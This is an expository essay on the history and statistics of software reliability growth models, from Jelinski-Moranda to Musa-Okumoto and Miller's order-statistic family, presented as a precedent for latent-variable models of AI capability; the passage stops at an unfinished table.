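# Software reliability growth models as a precedent for latent-variable models of AI capability

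## What it means to measure the reliability of software

Software reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Engineers can't determine this probability by reading the code, and any program of useful size has too many possible inputs to test them all, so they have to infer it from a limited number of test runs. In the early 1970s they began building statistical models to do this. A software reliability growth model describes how failures become rarer as programmers find and remove defects, and engineers use it to forecast the program's reliability after more testing or after release.

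People wanted to measure software reliability before most of the models existed. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, recounts how two participants at the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, Llewelyn and Wickens, complained that customers bought software "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". They wanted to measure a program's performance by experiment, with the number of experiments depending on the confidence required. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called testing a very inefficient way of convincing oneself that a program is correct. Both views can be right, because a program is either correct or not, while reliability is a matter of degree. A program with several known defects may still be very reliable.

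Software reliability growth models use test results to estimate a hidden property of a system, and software engineers have judged them differently. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, counted growth modelling among the most successful techniques available. They said that, given suitable data, engineers could generally obtain accurate estimates and know that they were accurate. The US National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) concluded that the models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software still in development, mainly because repairs sometimes introduce new defects. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Littlewood and Strigini had identified the same weakness. They also doubted many forecasts, since testers often cannot reproduce the conditions of real use.

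The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Evaluators infer a single capability score for an AI system from its results on many tests, and people read the score as a measurement of something in the system. Software engineers made a similar inference decades earlier, and the outcome is documented.

### Faults and failures

For example, a small program might take a parcel's weight, to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, and its destination, and return a price. The carrier charges a low rate for parcels up to and including 2 kg, and adds a surcharge for parcels over 20 kg bound for an island. The programmer made two mistakes. The code checks whether the weight is less than 2 kg instead of at most 2 kg, so a parcel of exactly 2.0 kg gets the higher rate. The code also omits the island surcharge.

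A fault is a defect in a program that produces wrong behaviour on some inputs. A failure is an event in which the running system does not deliver the required service. The wrong comparison is a fault, present since the programmer typed it. The failure happens when a customer with a 2.0 kg parcel pays too much. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until it causes an error, which they define as a wrong state inside the system. They note that many errors never reach the user.

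A program can meet its specification and still fail to deliver the "required service". Suppose the carrier's clerk had forgotten to write the island surcharge into the specification. The program would then price heavy island parcels as specified, and the carrier would still lose money on them. Avizienis and colleagues count this as a failure, because a specification can misdescribe what the system is for. Littlewood and Strigini likewise want engineers to define failure by its effect on the user, who does not care whether a lost document was the fault of the word processor, the operating system or the manual. Any count of failures depends on how failure is defined, so the assessor has to choose a definition before testing starts.

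"Fault" is the less well defined of the two ideas. A programmer could repair the 2 kg problem by changing "less than" to "at most", by adding a special case for 2.0, or by raising the threshold to 2.1 kg, since weights come in tenths. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, argue that this is normal, because people identify a fault by the change that fixed it, and many different changes would have fixed it. Two teams debugging the same program may find different sets of faults, and even different numbers of them. Frankl and colleagues therefore work with failure regions, which are sets of failing inputs that a single change to the program eliminates. Here the natural regions are the parcels of exactly 2.0 kg and the island parcels over 20 kg. The difficulty of defining a fault matters for the history of growth models because several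 of them treat the number of faults as a definite fact about the program.

### From failures to a reliability figure

Now let two firms use the program. At a bookshop, one parcel in 200 weighs exactly 2.0 kg, and one in 100,000 is a heavy parcel for an island. At a furniture dealer the corresponding frequencies are one in 10,000 and one in 50. Engineers call such a distribution of demands the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, combines it with the failing inputs in a formula that, for any kind of failure, comes to this:

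p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all inputs. For the bookshop, p is 0.005 + 0.00001 = 0.00501. For the furniture dealer, it is 0.0001 + 0.02 = 0.0201, about four times as high, even though both run the same code.

If the programmer corrects the comparison, the bookshop's failure probability drops by a factor of about 500, and the dealer's by half of one per cent. In both cases the program goes from two faults to one, so a fault count alone can't give a reliability figure. As Littlewood and Strigini put it, the assessor would also have to know how much each remaining fault contributes to the failure probability.

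For a system in continuous use, engineers prefer a rate. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of running time at a given moment. If μ(t) is the number of failures expected by time t, the failure intensity λ(t) is the slope of μ at t. A bookshop that prices 100 parcels per hour of running has, before the repair, an intensity of 0.501 failures per hour. While neither the program nor its use changes, λ stays constant. If failures also arrive independently of one another, the probability of a failure-free period of length t is

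R(t) = e^(−λt)

For an eight-hour day, this gives a reliability of 0.018 before the repair and 0.992 after it. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, measure t as the time the processor spends executing the program, because software can fail only while it is running.

During testing, though, the program does change. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, gives a typical test record: 24 failures in 72 hours, of which 16 fell in the first 32 hours and only 3 in the last 24. The average is one failure every three hours over the whole record, but one every eight hours over the last day. A manager deciding whether to release the program needs to know the failure intensity now, after the latest repairs, and the intensity to expect after another week of testing. The overall average is a poor guide because it includes versions of the program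 that no longer exist, and the last day's average rests on only three failures. Lyu calls finding the current intensity estimation and finding the future intensity prediction. A growth model does both by assuming a general shape for the decline in intensity and fitting it to the whole record, so both results depend on whether the assumed shape is right.

### Why a deterministic program needs probabilities

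Newcomers often object to treating software reliability statistically because programs are deterministic. The parcel program will always overcharge for a 2.0 kg parcel and never for a 1.9 kg parcel. Hardware wears out and breaks unpredictably, but software does neither. Reliability engineers themselves call software failures "systematic" and hardware failures "random", which can seem to imply that only hardware calls for statistics.

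Littlewood and Strigini accept that "systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault produces a failure, but deny that it describes the sequence of failures a user experiences. An assessor does not know which inputs make the program fail or which inputs will come, and would need to know both to do without probabilities. Someone who knew about both faults in the parcel program would still not know whether the next customer is carrying a 2.0 kg parcel. Even with a complete list of tomorrow's parcels, an assessor who had never heard of the faults could not identify the ones that will be mispriced.

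The probability of 0.00501 therefore depends on both the program and the bookshop's orders, not on any randomness in the code. An assessor who has only test results is also uncertain about the figure itself. Failures of a deterministic program need not be independent. If the bookshop sends out fifty copies of a boxed set that weighs exactly 2.0 kg, one order produces fifty failures, and the formula for R(t) gives the wrong probability of a day without failures. Zhao warns that, for the same reason, 2,000 linked observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

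Success on one input also doesn't guarantee that software will succeed on similar ones. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine, but the parcel program is right at 1.9 kg and at 2.1 kg and wrong in between. Musa and Ackerman note that changing a single bit of input can turn success into failure. They recommend a statistical approach, in which the assessor samples from the whole population of inputs instead of reasoning from one input to similar ones.

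### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

Testers hunting for faults instead choose cases where mistakes are likely, which for a tariff means the boundaries. A competent tester might try the weights 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 kg, each for a mainland and an island address. Three of those twelve tests fail, exposing both faults in a few minutes. However, this 25 per cent failure rate reflects the tester's skill in choosing cases and does not estimate the rate the bookshop will meet, which is half of one per cent.

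To estimate reliability, the tester instead draws, say, 2,000 parcels at random from the bookshop's past orders. About ten should fail. If exactly ten do, the estimate is 0.005, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.0024 to 0.0092. The method is slow at finding faults. The sample has only a 2 per cent chance of including even one heavy island parcel, so the missing surcharge will almost certainly go undetected. But the bookshop would hardly notice that fault, and the fault the sample does reveal causes nearly all of its failures. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, count it as an advantage that random testing from realistic use tends to uncover the most frequent failures first.

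Frankl and colleagues call the first approach debug testing and the second operational testing. They asked which leaves a program more reliable after programmers fix the faults it reveals. Their mathematical comparison found that neither is better in general. Debug testing works well if the tester is right about which mistakes are likely. But it can use up all the testing effort on faults that users almost never encounter, so the technique that exposes more failures may still leave the program less reliable. Operational testing depends on a test profile that matches actual use, which is often hard to obtain.

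One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester keeps track of the sampling. For example, a tester may run heavy island parcels a thousand times as often as the bookshop sends them and then give each of those results a thousandth of the weight. Zhao mentions this technique, called importance sampling, as a legitimate way to connect the two. It works only when the tester knows how often each kind of case occurs in real use, and a collection of hard cases chosen by hand doesn't include that information.

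### What a claim about a hidden quantity needs

Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, observe that testers often move arbitrarily from a finite series of results to a belief about future reliability. Reliability models were meant to make that step explicit. They treat failure intensity as a latent quantity, which nobody observes directly and an assessor infers from observations through a model. The National Research Council's chapter similarly notes that before deployment, engineers can count faults but cannot directly measure how prone the software is to fail in operation.

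Measuring a latent quantity requires a model that links it to the observations. The model for the unrepaired parcel program makes three assumptions, any of which could be false: each test is an independent draw from the bookshop's trade, each test fails with the same unknown probability p, and whoever checks the prices recognises every wrong one.

The claim also needs data that can identify the quantity. Identifiability is whether unlimited observations of the same kind could distinguish one setting of a model, or one model, from another. Suppose the tester records only pass or fail and sees ten failures in 2,000 tests. One fault that affects one parcel in 200 could produce this result, and so could five separate faults that each affect one parcel in 1,000. The two programs yield the same distribution of passes and fails at any sample size, so these data identify p but not the number of faults.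 More testing would only narrow the interval around p. To learn about the number of faults, the tester would have to record something else, such as which parcels failed.

Errors in checking cause the same problem. If the clerk who checks the prices misses half of the wrong ones, the log looks the same as it would if the program were half as prone to failure and the clerk caught every error. A second clerk trained from the same misprinted tariff would agree with the first, but their agreement would not show that either was right. Zhao makes this point about the people and AI models that now grade the output of language models. Because agreement among graders cannot reveal a bias they share, Zhao argues, statistical corrections for their errors need identifying assumptions and a set of independently audited cases.

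Lastly, the claim must yield predictions that someone can check. An estimate of 0.005 implies around fifty mispriced parcels in the bookshop's next 10,000. If the shop found 200, something would have to be wrong with the sample, the checking or the assumption that nothing had changed. Musa and Ackerman treat this comparison of test results with experience in the field as the last task of reliability measurement. They suggest building usage meters into products, because failure reports give no rate until one knows how much people ran the software. This check cannot distinguish the one fault from the five in the earlier example, because both accounts predict fifty failures. A model can therefore forecast well while the program and its use stay the same, and still be wrong about how many faults the program contains and what will happen when someone repairs one.

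## The first models, 1972 to 1979

Every repair changes the program, so anyone who forecasts reliability during testing has to make an assumption about what repairs achieve. Hardware engineers had already faced a version of this problem, and Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, points to a 1956 model from Northrop Aircraft that tracked how the reliability of complex equipment rose as engineers corrected its design. Cusick credits Hudson with the first model for software, in 1967, but most later work built on a model that Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972. Shooman published a similar one at almost the same time.

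### The Jelinski-Moranda model

Jelinski and Moranda pictured a program that contains N faults when testing begins. Each fault lies in wait for a random time and then causes a failure, at which point a programmer removes it. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution with rate φ. This means that in any short stretch of running time Δt, a fault that is still present has a probability of about φΔt of causing a failure, however long it has already been there. After i − 1 repairs, N − i + 1 faults remain, so the failure intensity before the i-th failure is

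λ_i = φ(N − i + 1)

With 12 faults and a φ of 0.01 per hour, for example, the intensity starts at 0.12 failures per hour, drops by 0.01 at each repair and reaches zero after the twelfth. The full set of assumptions is as follows:

- The program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults, N.
- Every fault has the same rate φ, which stays constant throughout testing.
- Faults cause failures independently of one another, so the gaps between failures are independent and exponentially distributed.
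- Testers notice every failure.
- After each failure, the programmer removes the fault responsible before testing resumes, and introduces no new fault.
- Testers draw their inputs at random in a way that represents actual use.

In *Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models*, Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen state the conditions about noticing failures and choosing inputs, which other accounts often leave out. In *A General Introduction to Software Reliability*, Van Pul considers the assumptions of independence, instant repair and perfect repair unrealistic. The assumption of instant repair matters least, because a tester can leave a fault in place for a while and count only the first failure it causes.

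The assumption of equal rates is harder to defend. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, accept exponential gaps between failures as a plausible way to express uncertainty about the next inputs, but object that even after a successful repair, nobody knows whether the programmer has removed a large fault or a small one. In the parcel program, correcting the comparison cut the bookshop's failure probability by a factor of about 500. Under Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions, correcting one of two faults would only have halved it. Later modellers gave faults unequal rates.

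### Estimating the number of faults

Suppose a tester has recorded n gaps between failures, x_1 to x_n. The probability density of the gap x_i is λ_i e^(−λ_i x_i). Since the gaps are independent, the density of the whole record is the product

L(N, φ) = Π φ(N − i + 1) · e^(−φ(N − i + 1)x_i)

where i runs from 1 to n. Statisticians call this product the likelihood when they treat the gaps as known and N and φ as unknown. The usual method of estimation, maximum likelihood, chooses the N and φ that make L as large as possible. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, takes the logarithm first, which turns the product into a sum:

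log L = n log φ + Σ log(N − i + 1) − φ Σ (N − i + 1)x_i

At the maximum, the slope of this expression is zero in both directions. For φ, that gives

φ = n / Σ (N − i + 1)x_i

The denominator counts each hour of running once for every fault still in the program, so φ is the number of failures per fault-hour. For N, the condition is

Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = φ Σ x_i

No simple formula solves this for N, so a computer searches for the value that balances the two sides.

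Suppose the four gaps between failures are 10, 8, 12 and 12 hours, which total 42 hours. If N is 12, the fault-hours are 12 × 10 + 11 × 8 + 10 × 12 + 9 × 12 = 436, and φ is 4/436, or 0.0092 per hour. The left side of the equation for N is then 1/12 + 1/11 + 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.3854, and the right side is 42 × 4/436 = 0.3853. The two sides are almost equal, so the estimate is about 12 faults. Eight remain, and the current intensity is 0.073 failures per hour, or one failure every 13.6 hours.

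That looks like a useful result. But if only the last of the four gaps changes, the estimates change as follows:

| Last gap | Estimated N | Intensity at the start (per hour) | Intensity after four repairs (per hour) | Expected next gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 4 | 0.136 | 0 | infinite |
| 12 hours | 12 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 13.6 hours |
| 9 hours | 99 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 10.0 hours |
| 8 hours | infinite | 0.105 | 0.105 | 9.5 hours |

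None of these last gaps would be surprising. In a program with 12 faults and a φ of 0.0092, the fourth gap has a 48 per cent chance of being shorter than 8 hours and an 8 per cent chance of being longer than 30. Ordinary random variation in a single gap can therefore move the estimated number of remaining faults from zero to infinity.

The estimate moves so easily because the likelihood is nearly flat. For the original four gaps, the likelihood peaks at 12 faults, but it is still 73 per cent of its peak value at 4 faults and 98 per cent at an infinite number. Reporting only the estimate of 12 would hide that the test had ruled out almost nothing.

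### Infinite faults and perfect programs

Littlewood and Verrall worked out when the estimate becomes infinite in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (1981). It is finite only if

Σ(i − 1)x_i / Σ(i − 1) > Σx_i / n

The right side is the ordinary average gap. The left side is a weighted average in which the first gap has weight 0, the second 1, the third 2, and so on, so later gaps count for more. The condition therefore requires the gaps to be getting longer, meaning that a least-squares line through them slopes upwards. With a last gap of 12 hours, the weighted average is 11.33 and the ordinary average is 10.5, so the estimate is finite. With 9 hours they are 9.83 and 9.75, which only just satisfies the condition. With 8 hours they are 9.33 and 9.5, and the condition fails. The likelihood then keeps rising as N grows and φ shrinks, while their product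 stays near 4/38, or 0.105 per hour, so the best fit is a model in which repairs make no difference to the failure rate.

Littlewood and Verrall thought that many of the nonsensical results users had reported came from fitting a model of growing reliability to data that showed none. They recommended checking the condition before fitting the model. Otherwise, as Littlewood and Sofer note, a user could easily mistake an infinite estimate for a fault in the computer routine that searches for the maximum. Littlewood and Sofer found one real case, System 5 in John Musa's collection of failure records, in which the problem persisted for the first 150 failures.

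The check prevents misuse but doesn't make the estimate reliable, because the condition can fail by chance even when all the model's assumptions hold. For a program with exactly 12 equal faults, the first four gaps give an infinite estimate about 42 per cent of the time.

An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, because it may lead a manager to stop testing too early. In *An Empirical Stopping Rule for Debugging and Testing Computer Software* (1977), Forman and Singpurwalla advised checking the whole likelihood curve when the estimated N is close to the number of faults already found. The tester divides the likelihood of each possible N by the maximum and compares the resulting curve with the bell-shaped curve that statistical theory predicts for an informative sample. If the two disagree, the tester waits for another failure and tries again. In the example with a last gap of 30 hours,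 the best estimate is 4 faults, all of them already repaired. But the likelihood of 5 faults is 97 per cent of the maximum, and that of infinitely many is 62 per cent. This curve is far from bell-shaped, so testing should continue.

Forman and Singpurwalla concluded that the estimates of N and φ can be trusted only near the end of debugging, when few faults remain. Littlewood and Sofer agreed but thought this was of little practical use, because a tester can't know that the end is near without already knowing N. An estimate of N close to the number of faults already found doesn't show that debugging is nearly finished, because it can occur at any stage. In Musa's System 3, every estimate from the 25th failure onwards implied that the programmers had just removed the last fault, and each time the program failed again. The same thing happened in System 40 between the 76th and 99th failures.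 In almost every data set that Littlewood and Sofer analysed, the model's predictions were too optimistic.

They explain geometrically why N is hard to estimate. On a graph of intensity against the number of repairs, the model is a straight line that starts at Nφ and slopes down to zero at N. The data all come from the left-hand part of the line, so they fix its starting height quite well, but a small error in the slope greatly shifts the point where the line meets the horizontal axis. In the last three rows of the table, the estimated initial intensity stays between 0.104 and 0.110 while the estimated N goes from 12 to infinity. Littlewood and Sofer therefore rewrote the model in terms of the initial intensity instead of N, with prior probabilities for the unknowns, and obtained better predictions on the sets of Musa's data they compared.

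The estimates improve with more failures. Lyu lists the individual gaps for the test record of 24 failures in 72 hours described earlier. The equations give an infinite estimate of N from the first 15 gaps. The estimate is about 370 after 16 failures, about 50 after 20, and 29 after 24. That last estimate leaves five faults and an intensity of one failure every 8.4 hours, close to the rate of one in eight hours over the last day of testing. Geurts and colleagues proved that if the assumptions hold, estimates of this kind stabilize when N is large and testers have found a substantial fraction of the faults, but testers don't know what fraction they have found.

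### Littlewood and Verrall: repairs with uncertain effects

In 1973, Littlewood and Verrall published a model with no fault count at all. Like Jelinski and Moranda, they used only the gaps between failures and ignored the program's internal structure. They also gave each gap an exponential distribution, but they treated its rate, Λ_i, as a random quantity instead of assuming that it falls by a fixed step. The rates are independent, and each follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, with mean α/ψ(i). The function ψ(i) describes the general effect of the repairs. The user chooses its form, and Abdel-Ghaly uses a straight line:

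ψ(i) = β₁ + β₂i

If β₂ is positive, intensities tend to fall from one repair to the next, and if it is negative they tend to rise. Averaging over the unknown rate gives the probability that the i-th gap lasts longer than x:

P(X_i > x) = (ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + x))^α

For example, let α be 2 and ψ(i) be 10 + 5i hours. The mean intensity is 2/15, or 0.133 per hour, before the first failure and 2/20, or 0.100, after the first repair, so the repair removes a quarter of the intensity on average. But both intensities are random draws, and the second is higher than the first 39 per cent of the time. *Reliability growth models* (Sommerville, 2008) explains that this is more realistic because programmers sometimes fail to remove a fault, or add a new one that causes more failures than the one they fixed. The average improvement also shrinks with each repair, from 0.033 at the first to 0.020 at the second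 and 0.013 at the third. Sommerville expects improvements to shrink because testers tend to find the most troublesome faults first.

The model doesn't estimate N, the total number of faults, so it avoids estimates that are infinite or equal to the number of faults already found. The fitted model can also show that a program is getting worse, which is why Littlewood and Sofer recommended it for records like System 5. Its disadvantages are that it has a third unknown to estimate, requires a choice of ψ(i), and doesn't give a manager an estimate of how many repairs are left to make.

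### Musa: execution time

According to Lyu, all modellers measured time by the calendar until 1975. This caused problems because the amount of testing varies from week to week. Suppose a program fails once in every ten hours of processor time and nobody repairs it. If testers run it for 40 hours in the first week, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, they should expect four failures, then two, then one. Measured by the calendar, the unchanged program's reliability appears to double every week.

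Early modellers tried to work around such effects. Shooman related a key parameter of his 1972 model to the number of people working on the project over time, and had to use different mathematical forms for different projects. Schneidewind recommended trying several reliability functions on each project and keeping the one that fitted best. In 1975 Musa, of Bell Labs, proposed measuring processor time instead of calendar time. Lyu reports that this change greatly simplified the models and improved their predictions. Musa and his colleagues also developed a way to convert results back into calendar time, which managers need for scheduling.

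Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, gives the failure intensity in Musa's basic execution-time model, after τ hours of processor time, as

λ(τ) = NBφ · e^(−Bφτ)

Here N is the total number of failures expected in unlimited testing. B, the fault reduction factor, allows for imperfect repair. If programmers remove a net 95 faults for every 100 failures, B is 0.95. Musa also split the rate φ into two factors, f and K. f is the number of times per hour that the processor could run through the whole program, executing each instruction once per pass. An engineer can calculate f from the size of the program and the speed of the machine. K is the average number of failures that each remaining fault causes per pass. If K is similar across projects, the engineer can estimate φ before seeing any failures.

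Musa measured time as processor execution time, but he kept Jelinski and Moranda's assumption that failure intensity is proportional to the number of faults remaining. Littlewood and Sofer praised his refinements but warned that his model could be no more valid than the assumptions it took from Jelinski and Moranda.

### Goel and Okumoto: a smooth decline

Goel and Okumoto's model, published in 1979, describes the count of failures directly. They assumed that the failure intensity is proportional to the expected number of faults not yet detected. If a is the total number of failures expected in unlimited testing and μ(t) is the number expected by time t, then λ(t) = b(a − μ(t)), where b plays the same role as φ. Starting from zero failures, this gives

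μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

λ(t) = ab · e^(−bt)

Goel and Okumoto also assumed that the failures form a Poisson process, in which the numbers of failures in separate periods are independent. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the intensity drops at each repair, whereas in Goel and Okumoto's it declines along a smooth curve fixed in advance. It therefore falls just as much over a week without failures as over a week with five failures and five repairs. Their model needs only the number of failures in each test period, so a project that keeps weekly totals can use it.

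Abdel-Ghaly justifies the independence assumption by supposing that the program starts with N equal faults, as in Jelinski and Moranda's model, but that N is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean a. Finding many faults early leaves fewer to find later, but it also suggests that the program had more to begin with, and these two effects cancel exactly. Here a is an average over programs that might have been written, so it need not be a whole number.

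Accounts of the model differ on whether it assumes perfect repair. Pai lists perfect repair among its assumptions. Geurts and colleagues say that in this model a detected fault may survive and cause more failures, which would explain why the intensity never reaches zero. They find the exponential curve arbitrary and suggest treating the model as an easily analysed approximation to Musa's. Both readings give the same formula for μ(t), so a good fit to the failure counts can't show which is right.

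The two models have the same average curve but can give different estimates. Fitted to the times of Lyu's 24 failures, Goel and Okumoto's model gives a value of about 32 for *a*, which leaves about eight faults, and a current intensity of one failure every 6.4 hours. Jelinski and Moranda's model gives 29 faults, which leaves five, and one failure every 8.4 hours. The difference comes entirely from whether N is assumed to be fixed or random.

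### Counting faults or measuring failures

By the end of the decade, modellers disagreed about what they should estimate. The models of Jelinski and Moranda, Musa, and Goel and Okumoto all include a number that people read as a count of faults or of failures still to come. Littlewood (1979), in *How to Measure Software Reliability and How Not To*, argued that this was the wrong quantity to estimate, asking, "Who cares how many bugs are in a program?" He held that the user cares about how the program behaves in operation.

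A fault count helps a project manager plan repairs, and van Pul describes rules for ending a test that compare the cost of finding and fixing the remaining faults with the cost of repairing them after release. Fault seeding, which Mills proposed in 1972, can estimate the count without a growth model. Someone secretly plants faults in the program, say 20. If the testers find 15 of these and 30 of the original faults, they have found three quarters of the planted ones, so the program probably began with 40 of its own. The calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Van Pul reports that in practice they are usually easier to find, so the estimate is too low. In this example, if the testers had found real faults at only half the rate of planted ones, the program would have begun with 80.

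Littlewood had the better case if the goal is to judge reliability. A fault count doesn't show how often each fault causes a failure, so the early models assumed that every fault caused failures equally often. The count was also the quantity that the data determined least well. In the four-gap example, shortening the last gap from 12 hours to 9 raises the estimated fault count from 12 to 99, but raises the estimated current intensity only from 0.073 to 0.100.

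Littlewood also wanted the people who measured reliability to be different from those who removed faults, so that the measurers would have no stake in a good result. He warned against summarising reliability by the mean time to failure, which may not exist. The mean is infinite if a program has even a small chance of being perfect, and in Littlewood and Verrall's model it is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. The median in their model is always finite. For example, it is 20 hours when α is 1 and ψ(i) is 20 hours. Littlewood preferred percentiles, such as the median, and failure rates.

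His argument applies most clearly to the program as it is now. A forecast of how the program will improve still depends on what future repairs achieve, which in Jelinski and Moranda's model depends on N. Of the two estimates above, 12 faults implies an intensity of zero after eight more repairs, while 99 faults implies 0.092 failures per hour, barely lower than the current intensity. Littlewood and Verrall's model does not use N, but its forecasts depend in the same way on ψ(i), whose form the user has to choose.

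## Faults of unequal size and models that cannot be told apart, 1980 to 1988

A forecast of what future repairs will achieve depends on how much each remaining fault contributes to the failure intensity. The Jelinski-Moranda model gave every fault the same rate, as did the later models of Musa and of Goel and Okumoto. In the early 1980s, work at IBM and experiments for NASA produced estimates of how much the rates differ.

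### Faults that cause one failure in 5,000 years

In 1984 Adams, of IBM, examined whether customers should install repairs for faults that had not yet caused them problems. A repair can introduce a new fault, so it is worth installing only if the old one would have caused enough problems. Adams therefore needed to know how often faults cause failures in service. He studied nine large IBM products, and according to Zhao, about a third of the faults observed in them belonged to a class that causes a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Such faults can be observed much sooner when many customers use a product, because across 5,000 installations each fault will cause about one failure a year.

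These faults hardly matter to any single customer. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 of them lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing one fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a few high-rate defects, which users met early in a product's life. He thought that once a product had some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to repair most newly found defects only after they had caused trouble.

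Adams's evidence came from products in real use, but one or two failures are too few to estimate well the rate of the fault that caused them. His conclusions rest on a distribution of rates across many faults. To measure the rate of a single fault, someone would have to put it back after each repair and wait for it to cause another failure.

### Debugging the same program fifty times

Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of Boeing did this for NASA. Nagel and Skrivan's *Software reliability* (1982) covers six programs, and Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan's *Software Reliability* (1984) adds six more. Individual programmers wrote the programs to fixed specifications, including one for a missile-tracking simulation and one for a set of earth-satellite calculations. Each program first had to compile and pass a few fixed tests. A computer then drew random inputs from a specified usage distribution and compared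 the program's output with that of an older program already in use for some time. When the outputs differed, the experimenters recorded the fault and the number of executions since the last failure, corrected the fault and continued. After each run they restored the original program with its faults and began again with new random inputs, making fifty runs for each program.

The experimenters estimated a fault's failure probability by dividing the number of runs in which it appeared by the total number of executions in which it could have appeared. In one of the satellite programs, a fault that appeared in 46 of the 50 runs had an estimated probability of 0.000285 per execution. The same program's most frequent fault had an estimated probability of 0.47, and its rarest faults had estimates of about four in a million, each based on a single failure. Every program in which the experimenters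 found more than one fault showed a wide range of probabilities. Nagel and Skrivan concluded from the first six programs that this variation invalidated many of the popular models.

The experiments also showed how a program's overall failure rate fell. The table gives the results for the same satellite program, in which the fifty runs exposed 15 different faults. The last two columns show what would have happened if all 15 faults had been equal in size, or if each repair had divided the failure probability by three.

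| Faults repaired | Measured failure probability per execution | With 15 equal faults | With division by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| 1 | 0.407 | 0.657 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.0397 | 0.610 | 0.0782 |
| 3 | 0.0245 | 0.563 | 0.0261 |
| 4 | 0.00978 | 0.516 | 0.00869 |
| 5 | 0.00217 | 0.469 | 0.00290 |
| 6 | 0.00110 | 0.422 | 0.00097 |
| 7 | 0.00033 | 0.375 | 0.00032 |

After seven repairs, the equal-fault figure is more than a thousand times too high. The geometric column is off by at most a factor of about two at individual steps, but it follows the decline all the way down. The next measured value, 0.00076 after eight repairs, breaks the pattern, but it is based on failures in only 15 runs. A geometric decline is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Nagel and colleagues found roughly straight lines for most of their programs. The programmers' experience seemed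 to affect where the line started more than how steeply it fell. Among four programs for the missile problem, the initial failure probability was 0.0013 for the one by a programmer with over 20 years' experience and 0.98 for the one by the most junior programmer.

To see how usage affects these rates, the experimenters reran two of the satellite programs with inputs concentrated near the equator instead of spread evenly over the globe. One fault that had caused a failure in about 1 per cent of executions never appeared in fifty new runs, and another appeared five times as often. But the overall decline kept much the same form.

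Other early assumptions had mixed results. The gaps between failures were close to exponentially distributed, except for the very long ones, but they were not independent. Nagel and colleagues expected a slight negative correlation between the time already spent in testing and the next gap. Most of the correlations were instead positive, some reaching about 0.5 in samples of around fifty runs, and the researchers could not explain why.

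These were small programs, each written by one person, and two programs for a fourth problem were too easy to be informative because each had one fault and then ran more than 20,000 times without another failure. But the main findings held up in further experiments. The Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) notes that Janet Dunham repeated the work twice with different collaborators, which is very rare in software engineering. *An experiment in software reliability*, a NASA-sponsored test of radar-tracking programs, also found significantly different fault rates and an approximately log-linear decline.

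### The Musa-Okumoto model

In 1984 Musa and Okumoto published a model that fits this pattern. In Goel and Okumoto's model, each expected failure lowers the failure intensity by the same amount. In Musa and Okumoto's, each lowers it by the same proportion:

λ = λ₀ · e^(−θμ)

Here λ₀ is the intensity at the start, μ is the number of failures expected so far, and θ sets the size of the reduction. If θ is 1.1, each failure divides the intensity by three. Because λ is also the slope of μ over time, the equation has the solution

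μ(t) = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θt)

so the model predicts that failures accumulate with the logarithm of testing time. Engineers call it the logarithmic Poisson model, because it treats the failures as a Poisson process, as Goel and Okumoto did.

A simple argument connects the logarithm with the NASA results. After t hours, testing has probably exposed the faults that cause failures much more often than once every t hours and missed those that cause them much less often. If each fault causes failures a third as often as the one before, testers have to triple the total testing time to find one more, and ten times as much testing finds about two more. In the model, the expected number of failures grows ever more slowly but without limit, so there is no total number of faults to estimate.

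### One family of models

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that most of the existing models were special cases of one general model. It keeps Jelinski and Moranda's exponential waiting times, independent faults and perfect repair, but gives each fault i its own rate φ_i. The tester then sees the faults' waiting times sorted from shortest to longest. Statisticians call sorted observations order statistics, which gives the model its name. Miller writes M(t) for the expected number of failures by time t, the quantity called μ(t) above:

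M(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−φ_i t))

λ(t) = Σ φ_i · e^(−φ_i t)

Each sum runs over all the faults. Suppose three faults have rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per hour, for a starting intensity of 1.11. After 20 hours of testing and repair, the expected intensity is 0.022. If the three faults had equal rates with the same total, it would be 0.0007, about thirty times lower. Testing tends to find the high-rate fault early and leave the others, so a model that assumes equal rates predicts too low an intensity later on. This may partly explain why Littlewood and Sofer found Jelinski and Moranda's model too optimistic on almost every data set.

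The general model places almost no restriction on the rates, and each well-known model amounts to a particular pattern:

| Model | Pattern of fault rates | Number of faults |
|---|---|---|
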